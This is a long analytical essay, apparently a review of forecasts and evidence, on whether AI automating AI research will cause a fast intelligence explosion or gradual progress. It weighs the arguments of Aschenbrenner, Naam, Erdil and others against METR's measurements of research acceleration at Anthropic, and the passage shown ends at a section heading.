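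He thinks automated researchers would also be better than human ones in ways the numbers don't measure. They could read every paper in the field, learn from each other's experiments and spend the equivalent of decades checking code for bugs.

His argument also doesn't depend on the loop sustaining itself. Even if each improvement is so much harder to find than the last that progress eventually slows, the initial jump in research effort would first produce a large one-off gain. He compares this to a country that raises its spending on science from 1% to 20% of national income. Its growth rate would eventually return to normal, but it might grow much faster for decades first. For superintelligence to arrive quickly, the burst only has to last long enough to close the gap between AGI and superintelligence.

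The weakest part of the argument is the claim that more researchers would mean faster progress. Nobody has measured what a millionfold increase in research effort would do, so Aschenbrenner relied on trends, economic models and his judgement that such capable researchers would surely find ways to use the same chips ten times as well. He accepts that limited compute rules out an overnight explosion, and that the last few tasks might be hard to automate, which could add a couple of years. In that case, AI would speed up the work by 1.5 to 2 times at first, then by three times or more, and finally by ten. The first stage is close to METR's finding that progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI.

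A takeoff of this kind needn't involve a sudden jump. Davidson also expected the final stretch to take less than a year, but didn't predict a break in the trend of steady improvement. Each model would still be somewhat better than the last, and new models would arrive much more often. Gradual progress so far is therefore only weak evidence against a short step.

### The comparison with mathematics

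Aschenbrenner wrote before AI systems had done much original research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues from what they have done since. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but he changed his mind within about three months, largely because of what AI systems had done in mathematics.

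In 2023, he recalls, a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 it took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. Soon after his essay appeared, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. According to the newsletter *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

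Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research will go the same way because it rewards the same strengths. AI systems have done best on well-defined problems, where they can try one approach after another without tiring and combine ideas from neighbouring fields. He argues that this kind of work matters less in mathematics than it seems to. Mathematicians want to understand things, and they value many theorems mainly for the new concepts that come out of proving them, so a system that worked through thousands of minor conjectures would add little. But AI companies want a training method that works, even if nobody can explain it, so a system that tested thousands of possible improvements could be enormously valuable.

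Aschenbrenner's main example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already seen the promise of attention, a technique that lets a network draw on whichever parts of a long text are relevant to the word it is processing. On this account, the ingredients were available, but putting them together took time. A lack of chips doesn't seem to have caused the delay, since Aschenbrenner notes that the first transformer took only eight chips and a few days to train.

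The example shows that a very important idea can go unnoticed for years even when small experiments would be enough to test it. It is less clear that an AI system would have found it sooner. In 2015 attention was one of many promising techniques, and the right combination is obvious only in hindsight. A system without good judgement might have had to test a great many other combinations first, which could take a lot of compute even if each experiment were small.

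In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), Ord sees very little evidence that AI has this kind of judgement. Computers took over calculation in the twentieth century and much of algebra after that, and AI is now taking over proof. Ord thinks the deepest work is asking the right questions and opening new fields, such as probability theory or the geometry of curved space. Brute force can't replace this, because more mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that settled each one in a microsecond would almost never reach one that matters. Mathematicians somehow go straight to the interesting ones. Nobody has a good test of this skill or good data for teaching it to AI, though Ord accepts that AI might acquire it very quickly.

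Ord was writing about mathematics, but he compares finding a good question to finding a good hypothesis in science, so his objection applies to AI research too. A poor hypothesis may even be a bigger problem there, because testing it takes compute. He also told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

Dwarkesh Patel quotes Ord's essay but uses its point to argue the opposite. He says AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask deep questions or open new fields. If persistence and broad knowledge can get it that far, it may not need much more to improve training methods. He adds that the past decade and a half of AI progress has required little new theory.

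This answer is good for research that improves on existing methods, but weaker if superintelligence requires a new approach. Ord thinks proving theorems within an established field runs into diminishing returns fairly quickly, and that progress picks up again when somebody opens a new field. If AI research works like that, systems that search only among combinations of known ideas would produce a burst of progress and then slow down. The burst might still be enough, for the reason Aschenbrenner gives.

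Another objection is that AI research is harder to check than mathematics, because no program can confirm that a model has become more intelligent in the way a computer can verify a proof. Cindy Wu, replying to the essay, argued that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel answers that good measures already exist. Developers judge pretraining by how well a model predicts text it has never seen, which is easy to score. He suggests other measures that don't depend on any particular way of building AI, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

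Wu also thought he had dismissed the difficulty of producing good data. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, had compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because people found better ways to filter it and generate it artificially, which AI researchers do without expertise in any other subject. An AI system that could do their job could presumably do this too, so the finding supports Wu less than it first appears to. The study covered public data sets, though, so it is weaker evidence about the specialised material that companies use in post-training.

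Prediction of unseen text is the best of these measures, because developers already use it and its results are hard to dispute. But it is a less reliable guide than a proof checker, which can establish that a proof is valid, because a gain in a small experiment may disappear in a full-sized model.

Dwarkesh Patel expects a very large speed-up if AI matches the best human researchers. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes his estimate that each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because AI systems already work about ten times as fast and don't stop for nights or weekends. He also expects them to build tens of thousands of times as many practice environments, where models learn by trial and error. These figures are for the amount of research work, and 50 times as much work may bring far less than 50 times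 as much progress.

### What could slow the loop down

Chan and colleagues concede that four kinds of friction work against the loop, one of which is diminishing returns. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, steady progress has taken more and more researchers, because they find the easier improvements first. Adding researchers all at once also speeds progress less than proportionally, since some repeat each other's work and some problems are hard to divide. Existing estimates for AI suggest that a growing AI workforce could more than offset diminishing returns, but their margins of error are wide.

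Research also needs compute for experiments and data for training. In a takeoff on existing chips, a vastly larger workforce would share much the same compute. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even today's rate of progress after 2028. People may also have little to teach a system that is already better than they are. Models can generate their own practice material in mathematics and coding, but in biology they may have to wait for slow, expensive real-world experiments.

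Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and a few of them could slow down all the others. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their usual pace, research would go ten times faster at most. Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up therefore leaves people at most 10% of the work. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate, or on how much they would slow the rest.

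Some steps in AI research take a long time however good the researchers are. The most important is the training run. If each run takes three months, only about four can be done one after another in a one-year takeoff.

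## The case that self-improvement is real but gradual

Many people who accept that AI is helping to build better AI don't expect a sudden jump. They think each round of the feedback loop yields less, because improvements get harder to find and extra AI labour brings extra waste. *Lossy self-improvement* treats AI models as central to AI development but predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than explosive. The essay borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

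In *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity uses "weak recursion" to describe a technology that is a key input into its own production. For example, iron tools help people make more iron. By that standard, AI has been improving itself for a long time.

### Naam's five types of self-improvement

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who was early to predict the rise of solar power and batteries, has tried to quantify AI self-improvement. His *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) sorts it into five types. In Type 1, AI makes human researchers more productive. In Types 2 to 4, AI has increasing autonomy, but each improvement still takes more resources than the last. Type 5 is a runaway loop, which requires accelerating returns.

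Naam sees real progress on the first two types. AI helps researchers and engineers inside AI companies, and powerful models can train and improve smaller ones. He has seen no clear evidence of Type 3, despite strong claims from the Chinese company Alibaba, and none at all of Type 4. He expects autonomous self-improvement eventually, but doubts that it would lead to Type 5 without a major conceptual breakthrough.

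Naam's position is therefore compatible with very fast progress. He thinks AI is already superhuman in games and some formal mathematics, where a machine can check its own answers. Noah Smith, introducing Naam's essay on the blog Noahpinion, adds that the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not an intelligence explosion happens first.

### How strong the loop would have to be

Naam's central claim is that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away. He calls the estimate tentative. A simplified model, which is an illustration and not his derivation, gives a sense of what the number means. Suppose something outside the loop, such as a delivery of chips, improves AI by one unit. The better AI then contributes a further g units, which lead to another g², and so on:

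total improvement = 1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g), if g is below 1

If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the loop keeps going without outside help. A loop that is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself has a g of 0.1 to 0.2, which makes the total 1.11 to 1.25. AI would then add 11–25% to the progress that comes from people, chips and money, and progress would stop without them.

Part of Naam's evidence in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* is that a large increase in AI activity has produced little extra research. He notes that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. That is about seven doublings in tokens and 0.7 of a doubling in experiments, or about a tenth of a doubling in experiments for each doubling in tokens. If that relationship held, doubling the number of experiments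 would take about a thousand times as many tokens. He also notes that AI works unaided on real research tasks at OpenAI only for short stretches, and he cites a statement from Anthropic that more powerful AI has been key to keeping progress at its current pace. If better AI is needed just to maintain that pace, it has less capacity to speed progress up.

The estimate depends most on the assumption that returns measured today will still hold once AI does all the research. At present people choose the experiments, review the results and step in when agents get stuck. Suppose AI handled 38% of the work behind each experiment and did that part 124 times faster, while people did the rest at their old speed. The number of experiments would rise 1.6-fold, as it did at OpenAI, even if AI's own work had no diminishing returns. The figures of 124 and 1.6 therefore don't show how much automating the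 rest of the job would help. It wouldn't help much if AI's work has steeply diminishing returns, but if people are the bottleneck, it could make research far faster, until the supply of chips for experiments became the limit.

Naam replies that full automation doesn't make diminishing returns disappear. He is surely right, but his estimate depends on returns diminishing about as steeply as they seem to now, and nobody has observed a fully automated laboratory. The number of experiments is also an imperfect measure of progress, because a team that uses AI to pick better experiments might learn much more while running hardly any extra.

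Newer evidence also points to a stronger loop. Naam argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. Two months later METR estimated that Anthropic's internal capability score was rising 1.9 times as fast as it had before October 2025, and Noahpinion quotes METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. AI would then be adding about 0.72 (80% of 0.9) to an earlier pace of 1. In the simplified model this corresponds to a g of about 0.42, so the loop would be about 2.4 times too weak, rather than five to ten times. The comparison is rough because it covers well-specified tasks at one company and the earlier pace already included some help from AI. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam answers that much of Anthropic's visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth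 in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

### Whether a million agents would help

A fully automated company could run a huge number of AI researchers at once, and Naam's second essay is about how much they would add. He distinguishes several ways output can depend on input. Independent jobs can scale linearly, so twice as many agents finish twice as many jobs. With power-law returns, output grows as the input raised to some power below 1. At a power of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input, and at 0.2 it takes 32 times. Logarithmic returns are weaker still, because each doubling of the input adds the same fixed amount to the output.

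In the experiments Naam reviews, adding agents speeds up work a great deal but helps much less with solving harder problems, where the gains look logarithmic or worse and sometimes level off completely. Models of an intelligence explosion assume much larger gains from added researchers. In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. By Naam's account, Chan and colleagues assume an even larger effect, in which doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast at a given level of software.

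The obvious counterexample is Navier–Stokes, the Millennium Prize problem that OpenAI's system solved in 88 hours with about 10,000 agents working in parallel. Naam replies that we need to know what the additional agents contributed, as well as how many ran. To find out, OpenAI would have to give the same problem to a much smaller team of agents.

A better reply to Naam uses his own point about independent jobs. If improving AI mostly means testing thousands of separate ideas, as Dwarkesh Patel argues, agents can divide much of the work without much loss. Poor performance on a single very hard problem would then matter less. Naam, however, expects the self-improvement loop to need new concepts before it can sustain itself, and he sees little sign that large groups of agents produce them.

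Even logarithmic returns don't settle how long the step to superintelligence would take. Naam is right that they can't sustain the loop if each doubling of software efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the one before, but they might sustain it for long enough to reach superintelligence. Suppose each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers but adds only one unit to research output, which starts at one unit. If each doubling takes 20% more research than the last, the first ten, a thousandfold gain in total, take about half as long as they would at the starting pace. Progress falls below the starting pace only after the sixteenth. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, the first ten take nearly 12 times as long as at the starting pace.

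So how quickly research gets harder matters a great deal, but the evidence on that is weak. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that it favours feedback strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* concludes that experts disagree wildly and need better data. Much of that data belongs to AI companies, and both Naam and Forethought's researchers want the companies to publish more of it.

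### Erdil and Besiroglu on the whole economy

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts more weight on the inputs to AI research other than researchers. He and his former colleague Tamay Besiroglu have argued that progress comes from compute, data and the use of AI across the whole economy, so automating one laboratory's research isn't enough.

AI companies have hired more researchers, bought more chips, gathered more data and won more customers all at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the progress came from research alone. If a company automates its researchers, research labor suddenly becomes plentiful while the other inputs keep growing at their old rates.

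Customers across the economy supply two of the other inputs. They pay for the chips, and their use of AI at work shows developers where models fail. A company could run millions of AI researchers and still know little about how an engineer runs a factory, because nobody has written most of it down. On this view, AI improves as it takes over more kinds of work, and the feedback loop that matters runs through the whole economy.

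Erdil gave his current view in November 2026, in a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, in Dwarkesh Patel's (2026) *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil said their main disagreement was over a "software-only singularity", another name for a software intelligence explosion. In the version he described, the supply of data is roughly fixed too, apart from what the AI systems generate themselves. The loop still runs for many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out, and perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil gives this up to a one-in-five chance over the next three years, but he thinks the evidence is too thin for more confidence.

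He still expects AI to advance quickly. By the end of 2027, he expects systems that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. Patel had planned the conversation as a debate, but the two men agreed on much more than he expected, including that society needs a serious plan.

Kokotajlo replies that the shortage of data is partly a weakness of today's algorithms, since current models need far more examples than people do. He expects automated researchers to fix this fairly soon, which would produce systems that learn quickly from any kind of experience. Tom Davidson also doubts that limited data would stop the loop, according to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). If they are right, a company could automate its own research first and then expand into the rest of the economy with much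 better systems, the reverse of the order Erdil and Besiroglu have in mind.

The recent acceleration at Anthropic is an early test, though both sides can cite it as evidence. Some sceptics of METR's report pointed out that Anthropic's spending on compute appears to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities, which fits Erdil's account. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. That counts against the simplest version of Erdil's argument, in which better models come simply from bigger training runs. It leaves open how much Anthropic gained from having more chips for experiments or from learning from its customers.

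### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether it is useful to forecast the step from AGI to superintelligence. In their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but still count as "normal" in their sense. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent, and they consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent.

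They also separate progress in AI methods from building useful applications, and both from adoption. A laboratory can invent a method in months, but a hospital or bank has to find a use for it, make it reliable, retrain staff and change its rules. So they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades.

Their later essays defend the thesis more than they revise it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They also warn that readers who came to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood the thesis. It concerns how technology spreads, so the strength of any one model is little evidence for or against it.

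In *At a glance*, an index of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor summarize one from May 2025 as claiming that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. In July 2025 they asked whether AI could slow science down, since producing more research isn't the same as making more progress. In August 2026 they reported on two case studies in which AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases are a small sample, and by saying "yet" they concede that the result may not last. But AI would have to take over open-ended work before a company could do without human researchers.

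Slow adoption is a much better reason to expect superintelligence to have gradual effects than to expect it to arrive slowly. AI companies are the fastest adopters of their own products. They can let a model design the next training run without waiting for hospitals or other slow adopters to approve it, so AI research could speed up enormously while most of the economy still worked as before. Slow adoption would delay the arrival of superintelligence only if AI companies needed the revenue or data from wider use, as Erdil and Besiroglu argue they do.

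The charge of incoherence is somewhat persuasive against vague talk of godlike machines, but less so against definitions that include a test. Genewein and colleagues' standard is that a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, which is clear even if it may be hard to measure. A system could meet that standard without being anything like a new species.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits the case for imminent superintelligence into three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will quickly transform the world. Each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale, so someone can accept that AI is moving towards automated research and superhuman ability while expecting the world to change over decades.

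### What more chips would change

These authors all expect gradual change, but for different reasons. The table compares the outcomes their arguments imply in two imaginary cases. In the first, the chips, buildings and power for a thousandfold expansion arrive overnight. In the second, AI takes over all AI research but nobody can buy another chip.

| View | A thousand times more compute overnight | AI does all AI research on today's chips |
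|---|---|---|
| Construction sets the pace | The main obstacle is gone | Progress soon has to wait for more chips |
| Naam | A large gain, with each further gain costing more | Faster progress that fades unless somebody makes a conceptual breakthrough |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | A large gain, until data and wider use fall behind | A burst that probably fizzles out early |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Better models, which society still adopts slowly | Better methods, which society still adopts slowly |

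Erdil and Besiroglu are closest to the view that construction sets the pace, since they too think a company needs much more compute. But even with a sudden surplus of chips, they would still expect to wait for data and for AI to spread through the economy. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a sequence that could connect the two positions. AI first improves software, then chip designs, and finally, with the help of robots, chip production, which has the longest delays. If the software feedback loop fizzles out, as Erdil expects, takeoff would depend on the slower loops, which AI would help run.

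Naam disagrees with Erdil about what is scarce. He thinks a conceptual breakthrough could make the self-improvement loop self-sustaining, so a laboratory with enough good ideas might not have to wait for the rest of the economy. He also accepts the idea of superintelligence and thinks AI has already reached it in a few narrow fields, so he is closer to Kokotajlo than to Narayanan and Kapoor on this point.

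## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Naam, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about what will happen once AI does most of the research at an AI company. AI already does a good part of it, so measurements from inside the companies are relevant to their disagreement. The most useful ones track how fast the models improve. Companies can more easily count the code their staff write or ask staff how productive they feel, but more code or higher reported productivity doesn't translate directly into faster progress.

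### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied Anthropic's internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to extracts quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key staff.

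METR's figure of a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots METR's chart and puts the new pace at about 29 points a year, which implies that the old pace was about 15. METR's overall judgement, which also draws on non-public evidence, is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

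The result depends a good deal on which models are included. Anthropic had earlier reported a 1.7-fold acceleration, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to newer, unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The 1.4 figure may be more relevant to the length of takeoff. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals, and if so, that part can't continue once Anthropic is ahead.

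METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up is tentative and applies only to the current pace. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, but that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps people do research and seldom makes a contribution entirely by itself. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly said that AI was speeding up the research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

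In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that dates from 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation. In public ECI data, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in the second half of 2024. OpenAI had just introduced reasoning models, which learn through trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models showed no change then, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with the first acceleration, because agents were still too weak to help much. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did.

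This fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025, but it is harder to reconcile with the claim that AI causes most of the acceleration now. The public chart isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because a better training method could also raise the pace and keep it high for some time. Another possibility, which dprkay prefers, is that progress jumped once when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models and then continued at 1.63 times the old pace. Further acceleration would be better evidence for a feedback loop, since a company can adopt reasoning training only once. METR did see evidence that some growth rates had risen again recently.

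Outsiders can't check METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to verify, but says that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. METR accepts donations but no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR had also thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because improvements get harder to find and progress relies on growing compute. Most of the staff on the project changed their minds after seeing the data, which is somewhat reassuring, but they still disagree about how to interpret it.

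METR found no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, training compute, compute for experiments or data would hold back progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. The finding is evidence against an imminent slowdown, but much weaker evidence about a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic's supply of chips was growing throughout.

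AECI also consists largely of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other tasks. METR says the index could also understate progress, because its growth has sometimes understated growth in AI's effects on the world.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI's acceleration of AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it.

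On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and adds little to METR's estimate of how much AI helps today.

Anthropic may have been slow to recognise the change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. KSL quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration".

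### Why twelvefold productivity doesn't mean twelvefold progress

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that is double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. If model progress had sped up as much as staff felt their work had, Anthropic would be making a decade of progress in ten months, but METR found nothing close to that.

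People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an early METR trial, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower. METR later repeated the trial with ten of those developers and 47 new ones, and in February 2026 it reported an effect of only 4% among the new developers, which it couldn't distinguish from zero. That result is hard to interpret because the developers and tasks that gained most from AI may have dropped out.

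Anthropic's polls have further weaknesses. METR called the October answers very weak evidence, partly because staff had put little effort into them. After Anthropic published an earlier survey with a fourfold productivity figure, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it. In a May 2026 review, METR criticised another Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

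AI can also increase the speed of work more than its value. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from only 1.4 to 2 times. AI makes it easy to write an extra test or build a more elaborate chart, so people do many things that they would previously have decided weren't worth the trouble. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

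Code output is a less subjective place to start. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, asked what it implies about research. Coding is only part of a researcher's job. Suppose it took up half of their time before AI, and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest standard model, the two kinds of work combine like this:

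research output = (code output)^½ × (other work)^½

Eight times the code then gives 8^½, or about 2.8, times the research output per person. The model assumes a particular balance between code and other work, and the formula would change if other work could replace code easily or not at all. But Kwa finds that the result changes little over a wide range of cases, because the eightfold increase already reflects how researchers chose to spend their time. If extra code were both very easy to produce and very valuable, they would have written even more of it.

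The eightfold figure is a bigger problem, because AI tends to write more lines than a person would for the same function, and some of the new code does little for research. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of Kwa's analysis, suggested that AI's code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of only 1.6. Kwa thinks the true uplift is probably above 2, but says that others at METR disagree.

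Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up each researcher would overstate how much it speeds up progress in the models. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and models improve through more training compute as well as better ideas. The table applies Cotra's reasoning on both points to the Slack polls and to Kwa's estimate. Its figures assume that labour and experiments matter equally for finding better software, that software normally supplies half of all progress, and that AI doesn't change the growth of compute.

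| What speeds up | From the October polls | From code output in the second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Each researcher's work | 12 times | 2.8 times |
| Progress in software | 3.5 times | 1.7 times |
| Progress in the models overall | 2.2 times | 1.3 times |

The second row is the square root of the first, because labour is only half of what goes into finding better software. The third row is the average of the second row and 1, because the half of progress that comes from training compute continues at its old pace.

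METR's estimate of about 2 lies between the two results. Part of the difference between them could be real, since staff had better models in October and Kwa's figure excludes help with non-coding work. The comparison can't confirm METR's estimate, because the equal weights are a judgement and the polls are weak evidence. But it shows that staff could be right about a twelvefold gain even if their company's models improved only about twice as fast.

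Cotra works through the same steps in reverse. She estimates that to double overall progress, AI would have to make software progress two to three times as fast, which means making researchers four to nine times as fast. She raises this to about ten times because a company that finds improvements faster runs out of easy ones sooner and needs ever more effort to keep up the pace. At that speed, each researcher would do ten days of work in one day. This is a much larger gain than having ten times as many researchers, since ten people rarely do ten times as much useful work as one.

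If Cotra is right, AI labour has already increased greatly at Anthropic, but limits on the other inputs are preventing most of the potential speedup. In that case, research is unlikely to speed up in proportion to the number of AI researchers, and a very large change in who does the work could produce only a modest change in the pace of progress.

### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic has tried to measure how much AI contributes to its research and development. It used Slack messages and other internal records to sort the work on a scale, developed by Epoch AI, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

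Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, where collaborating means doing large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no area of its research where Claude reached the top of the scale, at which an AI system would notice a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution with nobody involved.

The 26% could not by itself explain a doubling in the pace of research. If Claude did 26% of the old workload instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. The rest of the gain would have to come from tasks that people and Claude do together, which agrees with what staff told METR. The calculation is only a guide, because some of the work Claude leads may be work that nobody would have done without it. The index measures who does the work, not how much it improves the next model.

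Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation thezvi quotes, expects Claude to lead Anthropic's internal research by the middle of 2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Six months of data is weak evidence for this forecast. Claude's share of the work may rise quickly while it takes over routine tasks, then more slowly once the remaining work is choosing research directions and judging ambiguous results.

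Anthropic also disclosed that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. This number helps check estimates of how many AI researchers existing chips could run. It is close to Chan and colleagues' figure for OpenAI once that is reduced to 20,000 under cautious assumptions, and far below the 20 million they get if a company devotes all its chips to research. Most of the agents now running still need supervision.

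### Hours on benchmarks, minutes on real research

Whether AI systems can do research without a human supervisor depends partly on how long they can work without help. METR's best-known benchmark measures this as a time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if a model can complete it at a given success rate. At 80% success, the horizon grew from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

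Naam argues that such figures badly overstate what AI can do in a research laboratory. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for the tasks their own staff give to AI. By Naam's calculation, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam adjusts for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools the AI used.

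Forecasters often estimate a new model's time horizon from its ECI score, because the horizon has doubled with about every five-point gain. Naam finds that this method gives OpenAI a horizon of about nine hours, which is 33 times its real one, and gives Google a horizon 41 times its real one. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100, though its writers have since revised their forecasts.

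Much of the gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR's benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, but METR recognised that an expert who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Correcting for a tenfold difference would shrink the gap to about 3.3 times at OpenAI and four times at Google. AI would need at most two doublings to close it, which would take months at recent rates. Naam considers the remaining gap important because he thinks it is growing. Between June and October 2026, the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks lengthened much more slowly than the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

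A few months is a short period for judging a trend, and researchers may give AI vaguer or harder work as it improves, which would hold down its success rate. Even so, real tasks inside an AI company are much closer to an automated researcher's work than a benchmark with clear right answers is, so Naam's evidence is a good reason to distrust forecasts that predict full automation directly from the benchmark trend.

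It is weaker evidence against the speed-up METR measured. A researcher who checks an agent's work every 15 minutes can correct its failures and still get far more done than before. Without those corrections, an agent with an 80% chance of getting each step right would get ten steps in a row right only about 11% of the time. AI could therefore double the pace of research and still be far from doing it alone, and a large improvement in reliability would matter more than the same improvement in speed.

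### OpenAI's pretraining record

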